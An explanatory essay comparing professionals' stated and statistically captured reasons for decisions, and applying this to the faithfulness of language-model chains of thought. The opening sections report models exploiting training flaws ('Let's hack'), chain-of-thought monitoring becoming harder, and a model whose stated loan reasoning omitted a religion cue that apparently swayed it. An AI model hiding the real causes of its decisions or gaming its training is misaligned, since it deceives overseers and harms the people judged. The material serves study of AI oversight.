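# Experts' stated and actual reasons, and what the gap between them implies for the faithfulness of chains of thought

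## What does it mean for a stated reason to differ from an actual one?

Doctors, auditors and loan officers usually have to give reasons for decisions that matter a good deal to other people. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared the reasons professionals give with statistical analyses of their decisions, and the two only partly agree. The same comparison now matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out reasoning before they answer, and the people responsible for them read it to find out why a model acted as it did.

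Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. Her file contains her income, existing debts, repayment record and a few lines about herself. A loan officer reads the file, refuses the loan and writes that her debts are too high for her income. The bank then gives the same file to a language model, which writes a paragraph of reasoning, also refuses the loan and gives the same reason. Both explanations sound sensible, but reading them more closely will not show whether her debts led to the refusal in either case.

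Each item in the file is a cue, a piece of information that may influence the decision. The officer's decision policy is the regular way he turns cues into decisions from one applicant to the next, whether or not he could put it into words. The simplest model of a policy is a weighted sum, which multiplies each cue's score by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a refusal for anyone whose total is below a cut-off. The model can predict the officer's decisions even if he does no such sum in his head.

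He can, however, describe his policy. If asked to divide 100 points among the cues, he might give 50 to debts, 30 to income and 20 to the repayment record. These are his stated weights. Researchers estimate his captured weights by fitting a statistical model to many of his decisions, a method known as judgment analysis or policy capturing. If the captured weights were 20 for debts, 30 for income and 50 for the repayment record, the officer would be relying on the repayment record far more than he believes. Researchers call agreement between the two sets of weights self-insight.

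All of this also applies to language models in principle. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have language models choose between two options, such as drugs described by efficacy, safety and two other attributes. They then compare the attribute that a language model names as most important with the one that best explains its choice, according to a statistical model of its earlier choices.

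The bank's experiment has a real counterpart. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers. One pair of applications printed in the paper differs only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other, and it justified both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable concern in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Because the ratio was the same in both applications, it cannot explain why the decisions differed. A single pair is weak evidence, since language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore look for changes to the applications that tilt decisions in one direction over many pairs.

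### Chains of thought and why people read them

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes about a word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as reasoning before it gives its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. In a typical chain of thought, the model writes that the third side is missing, works it out by Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm) and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

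Users first obtained chains of thought by asking for them, with instructions such as "think step by step". Reasoning models write them routinely because developers have trained them to reason at length before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that developers reward good final answers in this training and mostly leave the reasoning alone, so the reasoning takes whatever form helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The model is under less pressure to produce respectable-looking reasoning than to produce a respectable-looking answer, which is a reason to trust the reasoning more. But rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for accurately describing how it reached them.

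A chain of thought is appealing to study because it is in ordinary language, while a language model's internal computation is arithmetic that researchers can translate only in fragments into anything like reasons. Korbak and colleagues recommend having an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, so that developers can block the action or look at it more closely. They give two reasons to expect this to work. First, on hard enough tasks a model has to write out its reasoning, because it can do only so many steps of computation in a row before it must write something down, and the text then serves as its working memory. Second, a model tends to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks, where it could do without the text. Models that exploit flaws in their training have often stated the intention in plain words, such as "Let's hack".

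Developers now typically monitor an advanced AI agent by having another review both its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats the ability to monitor its models as a core part of its formal arguments for their safety, and has so far monitored them partly through their chains of thought, as Wang, Low and colleagues report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Both organisations also expect or observe that models are getting harder to monitor, which makes it more urgent to know how good the reasoning text is as evidence.

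Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought an incomplete record, but argue that it can still be a useful extra layer of safety. That is fair for a monitor meant to catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to infer from a clean-looking chain of thought that nothing unstated influenced the answer.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness usually means the degree to which a chain of thought or other explanation reflects what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning.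 A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how good it looks, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from how decisions change when the cues change, and the same is true for the loan officer's letter.

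They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the process it describes loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match the process. Finding one therefore shows very little. It is more useful to know how faithful the explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of case, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

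Later authors have made the idea measurable, though they do not all measure the same thing. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between how much changing a concept shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. In a question about two people applying for a nursing job, the concepts might be their age, gender and skills. An explanation that never mentions gender implies that swapping the candidates' genders would not change the model's preference, which anyone can test by making the swap. This is close to comparing captured with stated weights, though how often explanations mention a concept is only a rough stand-in for the concept's stated weight.

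*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related cases. If a model gives a patient's age as its reason for a verdict on heart disease, the observer will expect a different verdict for a similar patient of a very different age, and can check whether the model gives one.

None of these definitions requires the reasons to be good. If an officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her surname, and writes exactly that, his account is faithful even though his decision is indefensible. Barez and colleagues include sound reasoning among the things to hope for in a chain of thought, but they concede that a model may reason badly, in which case a faithful chain of thought will describe that bad reasoning.

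### Omissions and false claims

An explanation can misrepresent the causes of a decision in two ways. It can leave out a cue that influenced the decision (an omission) or cite a cue on which the decision did not depend (a false claim). In the pair of loan applications above, if religion tipped the decision, the model's reasoning contains an omission. It doesn't necessarily contain a false claim, because the debt-to-income ratio may also have mattered. The model might have approved both applications if the ratio had been far lower.

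US lending law already addresses both faults. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rules on refusing credit, and its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When the lender uses a scoring formula, the reasons must relate only to factors in the formula, which rules out false claims, and must include every factor that was a principal reason, which rules out the most important omissions. The lender can leave out minor factors, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. When a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must relate to items in the record that the officer actually reviewed. This is a weaker safeguard, because an officer can review an item and give it no weight.

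In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) define the two errors precisely. They ask a model a question and include outside information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. If the model gives that answer, they ask four more times without the information. They count the information as influential if the model gives the suggested answer at most once in those four attempts, and as non-influential if it does so three or four times. They exclude cases with two as inconclusive. They also count the information as non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer in the first place. The model makes an omission when it fails to credit influential information, and a false claim, which they call a false attribution, when it credits non-influential information.

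Counting both errors matters because a model could easily avoid either one alone. If it always credited the user, it would never commit an omission, and if it never credited anyone, it would never make a false claim. Zhou and colleagues therefore average how often the model credits information that influenced it and how often it refrains from crediting information that didn't. Both of these strategies score 0.50, the same as guessing.

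Removal tests can give an odd result when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant who has large debts and a bad repayment record, either of which would have been enough for him to refuse. Removing either one alone doesn't change his decision, so by the removal test neither cue was influential. "I refused because of her debts" then counts as a false claim, though most people would not call it false. In a weighted sum, both cues count as influential because each lowers the total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether the answer depends on the information, not whether the model relied on it internally.

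Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a cue. For Arcuschin and colleagues, a chain of thought that only repeats the applicant's religion while listing the facts has not cited it as a justification, but one that dismisses religion as "not a factor" has raised it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, set a stricter standard. They study models that tailor their answers to a user's known preferences, and they look for a sentence stating the decision to do so. The same text can therefore count as an omission in one study but not in another, so omission rates from different studies are comparable only if the standards match.

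### Describing a cause and being one

Whether a text describes the causes of an answer is a separate question from whether it is one of those causes. In a summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call the first property explanatory faithfulness and the second causal faithfulness. If the officer refused the loan on Monday and wrote his letter on Tuesday, the letter played no part in the refusal, but it may still describe his reasons accurately. If he had instead worked out the ratio of debts to income on a notepad and refused when he saw the figure, those notes would have been part of the cause.

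A written step can also influence the answer without revealing the reason for it. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the wrong line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. This is a planted hint, a cue that experimenters add to see whether it changes the answer and whether the model discloses it. A model may copy the line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the figure came from. That step may well have carried the wrong number into the answer, but a reader would mistake the 32 for an addition error and never learn of the hint.

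The two properties call for different tests. To test whether a step in the text is a cause of the answer, one can alter the step, for example by negating a statement, and see whether the answer changes. To test whether the text describes the causes, one has to alter the cues in the case and see whether the text accurately reflects their effects on the answer. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. How far chains of thought cause the answers that follow them is an empirical question.

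### General accounts and accounts of one case

A stated reason can describe a general policy, as in "I weigh income most," or a single decision, as in "I refused this applicant because of her debts." In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the first kind of explanation global and the second local, and their example of a local explanation is the reason for rejecting a particular loan application.

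The officer could truthfully make both statements. Freedman and Toni calculate what an attribute contributes to a choice by multiplying its weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. The same method works for a loan if one compares the applicant with someone who only just qualified. Suppose the weights are 3 for income, 2 for debts and 1 for the repayment record, and the applicant has the same income as that person but is two steps worse on debts and one step worse on her record. Debts then contribute 2 × (−2) = −4 and the record 1 × (−1) = −1, while income contributes 3 × 0 = 0 to the refusal even though it has the largest weight in the policy.

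Even when every weight is known, the main reason for a single decision also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB accepts more than one method for picking the reasons behind a refusal by formula. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose that applicants in general earn two steps more than those who just pass, and are otherwise like them. Compared with applicants in general, income contributes 3 × (−2) = −6 and becomes the main reason for the same refusal under the same formula.

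Studies of experts have mostly tested general accounts, by asking a professional how much each cue matters and comparing the reply with weights estimated over many cases. A chain of thought is mostly an account of one case, and a model that has written a thousand of them may never have stated a general weight. Matton and colleagues score a whole dataset by averaging the scores for single questions. This average indicates how trustworthy the single-case explanations are overall, but not whether the model could describe its own general policy. An auditor who is wrong about how much weight she gives to cash flow in general might still know exactly why she flagged one company's books last week. Conversely, a model could describe its policy accurately but misreport a particular decision.

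## How do researchers measure which cues a professional uses?

Judgment analysis, the method of estimating captured weights from many decisions, comes from the study of perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted to know how people judge things they cannot observe directly, such as the true size of a distant object. People infer these things from cues, such as the size of the image on the retina, and no single cue is fully reliable. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens, with the object on one side and the person's judgment on the other. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces this picture to his colleague Fritz Heider, but Brunswik was the one who cared about experiments and measurement.

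Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to professional judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists judged the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond took four features of the responses as cues and compared how strongly each was related to the patients' tested IQs and to each psychologist's judgments. Some of the psychologists relied on cues that had no bearing on IQ, and others neglected cues that did. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, earlier researchers had mostly studied how accurate clinicians were, while Hammond also studied how they arrived at their judgments.

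In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) studied how people make judgments without assessing their accuracy. He compared the weights captured from each person's judgments with the weights that person stated. Most later research on self-insight uses this design.

The name "policy capturing" comes from US Air Force researchers who wanted a formula that would reproduce how counsellors matched recruits to jobs. Many people use it interchangeably with "judgment analysis". Some specialists quoted in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* now reserve "judgment analysis" for studies that use realistic cases and model the world being judged.

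### Choosing the cues and writing the cases

To learn how a loan officer scores applicants from 0 to 100, researchers first list the cues he might use, drawing on interviews, old files and observation of him at work. When Hammond and his colleagues studied how engineers judge highway safety, they used ten features, such as lane width, that specialists had called essential. An omission at this stage is hard to repair, because no statistical method can estimate a weight for a cue that nobody recorded.

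The researchers then write the cases. Hoffman wanted every judge to see the same fixed set of facts, expressed as numbers or categories, so that anything consistent in the judgments had to come from those facts. Medical researchers do this with "paper patients", short written cases that list symptoms and test results. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) explains that paper patients separate judgment from observation. Two doctors who examine the same joint may disagree about how swollen it is, but in a written case they both read the same figure.

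Written cases are useful only if doctors judge them as they would judge real patients. In one test, rheumatologists judged the severity of disease in their clinic patients and, some weeks later, judged the same observations on paper. A typical doctor's two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The match was weaker but still reasonable in a similar test with ear infections.

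The hardest choice for researchers is whether to make the cues vary independently. Among real applicants, income and credit history tend to go together. If they went together perfectly, a loan officer who looked only at income would give the same scores as one who looked only at credit history, and researchers couldn't tell from the scores which cue an officer used. To avoid this problem, they can invent applicants so that a high income comes with a bad credit history as often as with a good one. With three cues at two levels each, eight applicants cover every combination.

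The number of possible combinations grows quickly as cues are added. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) describes Paul Slovic's study of stockbrokers, in which covering every combination of eleven two-level facts about a company would have required 2,048 cases. Slovic used a carefully chosen sixteenth of them, 128 companies. This works if the effect of one fact does not depend on two or more others at once.

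The usual statistical measures of a cue's importance agree when cues are independent but can contradict one another when cues are correlated. In Hoffman's example, one cue correlates at 0.40 with the judgments and another does not correlate with them at all, but the two cues correlate at 0.71 with each other. A standard regression gives the first cue a coefficient of 0.80 and the second −0.57. Someone reading the coefficients would think that the judge paid a lot of attention to the second cue, but its coefficient would be the same even if the judge had never seen it.

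Making cues independent of one another produces odd cases. A nurse may never have met an unconscious patient whose other signs are all normal, and may judge one differently on paper than she would on a ward. Brunswik thought that researchers should sample cases as carefully as they sample people, from the population to which they want to generalise, an approach he called representative design. Hammond championed it all his life but admitted that he had not always practised it, for fear of becoming isolated from his colleagues. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 78 papers and found that 62% of the laboratory studies whose cue correlations could be classified used unrelated cues, while none of the field studies did.

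In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) drew 25 cases at random from the records of 673 hospital patients. They asked 97 nurses and nursing students to judge whether each patient was at risk of acute deterioration, using five cues that included heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. They calculated a cue's weight by dividing the size of its correlation with a participant's judgments by the sum of the sizes for all five cues, so that each participant's weights added up to 1. The cases were realistic for written cases, but the weights are harder to interpret. If feverish patients also have fast heart rates, a nurse who looks only at heart rate will appear to give some weight to temperature.

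Researchers can tell more clearly which cues moved a judgment when the cues vary independently, but the result comes from a set of cases that the professional may find strange.

### Collecting judgments and repeating cases

Researchers can infer almost nothing about a judge's policy from one judgment, so each judge has to work through many cases. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, the average participant made 88 judgments. Studies with more cues need more cases, because a regression with many cues and few cases will fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, researchers usually test the model on judgments that weren't used to build it. Hammond modeled each psychologist from their judgments of 39 patients, then used the model to predict that psychologist's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85.

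Researchers should show some cases twice to check whether a professional judges them consistently. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which university staff assigned salaries to 175 profiles of colleagues, 25 of them repeats. If a judge gives the same profile two different salaries, the cues cannot explain the difference. Kirwan and colleagues report that most doctors who judged duplicate cases were fairly consistent, with correlations above 0.7, but that on some tasks a few doctors' repeated judgments showed no reliable relation to each other. Those doctors hardly had a policy on those tasks, so it makes little sense to ask whether they could describe it.

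### Fitting a model to each judge

The researchers now look for the weights that best reproduce one judge's scores. They usually do this by linear regression, which chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total. The model is

Yₛ = βₛ₁X₁ + βₛ₂X₂ + … + βₛₖXₖ + εₛ

Here Yₛ is the judgment, and the subscript s stands for the subject who makes it. X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the k cues, and βₛ₁ to βₛₖ are the weights the subject gives them. The error, εₛ, is the difference between the judgment and the weighted sum. The equation leaves out a constant, which researchers add when they want predictions on the subject's own scale.

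Researchers fit a separate regression for each judge, because an average over several people may describe none of them. Kirwan and colleagues describe two rheumatologists who cared for the same patients and had similar beliefs about how they judged them. Models built from the doctors' judgments of 50 patients described on paper showed that one doctor relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

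Raw weights depend on the units of the cues, so the weight for income is much smaller if income is measured in dollars than in tens of thousands of dollars, even though the officer's policy is the same. To standardise a weight, researchers multiply it by the standard deviation of its cue (a measure of how widely the cue varies across the cases) and divide it by the standard deviation of the judgments. They can then compare the weight for income with the weight for years at an address. They often also rescale the weights to add up to 1 or 100.

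Other measures of a captured weight use R², the share of the variation in the judgments that the whole model explains. Hoffman multiplied a cue's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the judgments and divided by R². In his example of the cue that looked important but wasn't, this gives weights of 1 and 0. Kirwan and colleagues prefer to drop each cue in turn and measure how far R² falls. When the cues are independent, these two measures agree, and both depend on squared coefficients. If one standardised coefficient is twice another, dividing 100 points in proportion to the coefficients gives 67 and 33, while Hoffman's measure gives 80 and 20. Researchers studying self-insight therefore have to choose which measure to compare with a judge's stated weights.

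### The lens model equation

So far the regression covers only the judge's half of the lens. The other half concerns the outcome, such as whether borrowers repay. Researchers model it in the same way, by fitting a regression of the outcome, Yₑ, on the same cues. The subscript e stands for the environment. The lens model equation connects the two halves:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

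The term on the left, rₐ, is achievement, the correlation between judgments and outcomes. Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the outcome model's predictions, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues. Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of the judge's model. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and it is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome model does. C is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is positive if, for example, the officer uses a helpful cue that the researchers left out of their list.

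Suppose an officer's weights match the outcome model perfectly (G = 1), the file predicts repayment at Rₑ = 0.7, and his own scores follow his weights at Rₛ = 0.8. If C is zero, his achievement, rₐ, is 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. It is only moderate, even though his weights are right, because the cues are imperfect and he applies his policy unevenly. These measures are all correlations, so they miss some kinds of error. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, point out that two judges' estimates can correlate equally with the truth even when one judge's are much further from it. For example, adding 20 points to all of the officer's scores would not change his rₐ.

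Many studies have no outcome to compare judgments with, or do not need one, so they use only the judge's half of the lens model. Measuring self-insight requires only Rₛ, the weights behind it, and the judge's own account, which is not part of the lens model.

### How well linear models fit

A weighted sum is a crude model of professional judgment, but it fits better than one might expect. Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 sets of tasks and conditions, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The correlation between the model's predictions and the actual judgments (Rₛ) had a mean of 0.80 and a median of 0.83, and ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. At a correlation of 0.80, the model accounts for 64% of the variation in the judgments.

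Models of judges were also more accurate than the judges. Average achievement was 0.55 for the judges and an estimated 0.64 for models that applied the same judges' weights consistently. This suggests that the regressions captured a real policy despite the judges' inconsistency, and that most of what the models left out did not make the judges more accurate.

The figures come mostly from novices, who supplied 200 of the 259 sets. In the 27 sets that involved experts, mean Rₛ was 0.83. Karelaia and Hogarth also left out studies without outcome data, so their averages do not cover the many studies that looked only at the judge.

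A regression may fit poorly because the judge is inconsistent, uses a cue that the researchers left out, or combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot express. Repeated cases help to separate inconsistency from the other two causes. Hoffman had people judge the intelligence of 100 others from nine facts about each, and then do it again several days later. For one judge, the regression's predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.829, and the two rounds of judgments correlated with each other at 0.836. Even a perfect model of this judge's policy would be expected to correlate with a single round at only √0.836, or 0.914. Dividing 0.829 by 0.914 gives 0.907, which leaves about 18% of the consistent variation unexplained. For another judge, after the same correction, a weighted sum explained all of the consistent variation.

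### Paramorphic models

A linear model can fit a judge's decisions well even if the judge doesn't add up weighted cues. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. Just as the chemical formula doesn't show which structure a crystal has, a paramorphic model reproduces the judgments without showing what mental process led to them.

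Loan officers who give the same applicants the same scores have identical regressions, even if they reach those scores in different ways. One officer might start at 70 for a good income or 30 for a poor one, then add or subtract 10 for credit history. A second might start everyone at 50, add or subtract 20 for income, and then add or subtract 10 for credit history. A third might remember similar applicants and give the scores they got.

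Professionals often say they look for patterns rather than just adding things up. Hoffman discusses a psychologist who judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores and described elaborate rules, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only when extreme. A model built to follow these rules correlated with the psychologist's judgments at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a weighted sum of the eight scores. The psychologist may still have thought in patterns, since a weighted sum can imitate many kinds of rule, and Hoffman warns against concluding much from one person.

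In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' thinking was nearly identical to multiple regression. But by 1996, according to Dhami and Mumpower, he was calling his emphasis on regression a "sin of commission" and pointing out that the lens model doesn't require it.

A paramorphic model can still be good evidence about influence. If researchers set the cues themselves and vary them independently, the weight for income shows how much the officer's scores change, on average, when income changes, however he arrives at them. It does not show that he noticed the effect or would call income a reason. The average can also hide differences between cases. Brunswik expected people to switch between interchangeable cues from one case to the next, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that a single set of weights cannot represent this.

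### Asking judges for their weights

Researchers need the judge's own account in a form they can compare with the regression. Hoffman found that people struggled to put their methods into words, and that some described procedures too complicated to score. He therefore asked them to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Judges understood the task easily, and no researcher had to interpret what they meant. But a judge who does not believe he uses a weighted sum still has to describe his method as if he did.

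Ranking the cues is easier still, but researchers then have to convert the ranking into numerical weights. John and Edwards describe several formulas for this. For three cues, one formula gives weights of 50, 33 and 17, and another gives 55, 27 and 18. The judge's ranking provides no basis for choosing between them. Researchers can also ask judges to rate each cue separately, for example from 0 to 100, or to compare the cues two at a time. In another procedure, the judge gives the least important cue 10 points and scores the others in proportion, so a cue three times as important gets 30.

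In 1975, Cook and Stewart compared seven methods for having people state how much weight they give each cue. People judged applicants for financial aid, described by three cues, and applicants to graduate school, described by seven. John and Edwards report that the choice of method made little difference, though dividing 100 points among the cues did slightly better than the other methods on both tasks. On average, the stated weights accounted for 74% of the variation in the financial aid judgments and 53% in the admissions judgments. Regression weights accounted for 80% and 66%, after a correction for overfitting.

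This seems to conflict with *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods* (Bottomley, Doyle and Green, 2000), which found that rating cues separately and dividing points among them produce very different sets of weights. Both findings can be true, because quite different weights often lead to similar predictions. In Cook and Stewart's study, giving every cue the same weight accounted for 62% and 39% of the variation. Stated weights should therefore count as evidence of self-insight only if they predict the person's judgments better than equal weights do.

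### Two indices of self-insight

The most direct index is the correlation between the stated and the captured weights. It is high when the cues that the judge rates above average in importance also have above-average influence, roughly in proportion.

The other index measures how well the stated weights predict the judge's scores. Researchers use the weights to calculate a score for each case, then correlate these scores with the ones the judge gave. Kirwan and colleagues did this with rheumatologists, whose stated weights predicted their judgments much less well than regression models did. The comparison is fair only on new cases, because a regression has an advantage on the judgments used to fit it.

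Inconsistency lowers this second index even for a judge with perfect self-knowledge, and the lens model equation shows by how much. If the stated policy takes the place of the environment, Rₑ is 1, because the cues fully determine the stated policy's judgments. The equation's second term is then zero, and the index equals G × Rₛ. An officer who states his weights perfectly but applies them at Rₛ = 0.8 will score 0.8, so it is better to compare the index with Rₛ than with 1.

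Neither index is enough on its own, as a small example shows. A loan officer sees three independent cues, each coded +1 if it is favourable and −1 if it is not. He is perfectly consistent, and his scores follow the formula

score = 50 + 20(income) + 10(credit history) + 0(years at address)

When researchers ask him to divide 100 points, he gives 40 to income, 35 to credit history and 25 to years at address.

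| Cue | Weight in the formula | Captured weight out of 100 | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 67 | 40 |
| Credit history | 10 | 33 | 35 |
| Years at address | 0 | 0 | 25 |

To correlate the two sets of weights, one first subtracts each set's average from its weights. The formula's weights become 10, 0 and −10, and the stated weights become 6.67, 1.67 and −8.33. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 150. The lengths of the two sets (the square root of the sum of squares in each) are 14.14 and 10.80, and dividing 150 by their product gives a correlation of 0.98. By this measure the officer has almost perfect self-insight, although he gives a quarter of his points to a cue he never uses.

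The correlation doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the average or spread of each set of weights. The officer put the cues in the right order with roughly the right spacing, and the correlation measures only that. It is even less informative with only two cues. John and Edwards point out that weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, though the first policy gives the second cue almost no weight and the other weights the two cues almost equally.

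The second index is more critical of the officer. Because the cues are independent and all vary equally, the correlation between his actual scores and those of his stated policy is

(20 × 40 + 10 × 35 + 0 × 25) / (√(20² + 10² + 0²) × √(40² + 35² + 25²)) = 1,150 / (22.36 × 58.74) = 0.88

This figure is less impressive beside 0.77, the figure for an officer who gave every cue the same weight. It also hides some cases in which the stated policy would rank two applicants in the opposite order from the officer's ratings. For example, the officer gives 60 to an applicant with a good income, a bad credit history and a new address, and 40 to one with a poor income, a good credit history and years at the same address. Under the stated policy, the first applicant's total is 40 − 35 − 25 = −20 and the second's is −40 + 35 + 25 = 20.

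The indices can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a colleague's formula has weights of 11, 10 and 9, and she states weights of 30, 33 and 37. She ranks the cues in reverse order, so the two sets of weights correlate at almost −1. But her stated policy's predictions correlate at 0.99 with her scores, because both policies weight the cues almost equally. The first index alone would therefore badly understate her self-insight.

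A careful study therefore reports both indices and the weights. For the first officer, the simplest summary may be that he misallocated 27 of his 100 points, 25 of them to years at address. This matters when he has to explain a decision. If he tells an applicant that he marked her down for moving house recently, his claim is false, and a correlation of 0.98 would not reveal that.

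## How far do professionals' accounts match their decisions?

Researchers have found many real professionals making much the same mistake as the invented loan officer, who gives a quarter of his points to a cue he never uses. One well-documented case is a group of British family doctors deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs.

### Family doctors and cholesterol drugs

*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of 35 general practitioners (GPs) recruited in 1993 in and around Plymouth, England. Each GP read descriptions of about 130 imaginary patients on a computer, one per screen. All the patients had raised cholesterol, and each screen listed 12 other facts, such as the patient's age, whether they smoked or had diabetes, and whether they wanted medication. The GP clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how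 likely they were to prescribe it. GPs could not refer patients to a consultant, and had to assume that they had already given the usual advice about diet and smoking.

A program generated the patients at random and kept the correlation between any two cues below 0.20. Right after the last patient, a researcher asked the GP about each cue in turn. The GP said which end of the cue's range made prescribing more likely, or that it made no difference, and then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced the decisions. The questions were about the 130 decisions the GP had just made, so they should have been easier to answer than questions about prescribing in general.

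Evans and colleagues obtained stated weights from 34 GPs and usable decisions from 33. The table shows how many GPs said that each characteristic made them more or less likely to prescribe, and how many had a statistically significant weight for it in either direction.

| Patient's characteristic | Said more likely (of 34) | Said less likely (of 34) | Significantly more likely (of 33) | Significantly less likely (of 33) |
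|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Older | 0 | 26 | 1 | 9 |
| Male | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lower social class | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardened arteries | 28 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Heavier smoker | 11 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Followed diet advice | 22 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Heavier | 5 | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| Wanted the drug | 27 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
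| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| More demanding personality | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The GPs were right about cholesterol, which they all named and which had a significant weight for 31 of the 33. Their accounts of the other cues were much less reliable. Of the 34 GPs interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, but it had a significant weight for only 7 of the 33. Since the two groups differ by one doctor, at least 23 GPs claimed this influence when it had no significant weight in their decisions. Adding up the columns shows that the average GP named about ten of the 13 cues as influences, while about four had a significant weight.

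A weight that falls short of significance isn't necessarily zero. With 130 patients and decisions this variable, a standardised weight has to be roughly 0.14 to be statistically significant. The mean weight for family history was 0.06, so many of the GPs may have given it a little weight, and some of their claims were exaggerations rather than inventions. But the exaggeration was large. Family history had a median rating of 7 out of 10, the same as diabetes, which had a mean weight of 0.15. Cholesterol had a median rating of 9 and a mean weight of 0.38, about six times that of family history.

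Evans and colleagues also plotted each GP's stated weight for each cue against the captured weight. Cues that GPs said they had ignored mostly had captured weights close to zero. The points spread out as the stated weights moved away from zero, both for cues that made prescribing more likely and for cues that made it less likely. If the GPs had described their policies perfectly, the points would lie close to a rising line. Among the cues that GPs rated at 8 or 9, some had large captured weights and others had almost none.

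GPs were therefore usually right when they said that a cue had played no part in their decision, but less reliable when they said that one had.

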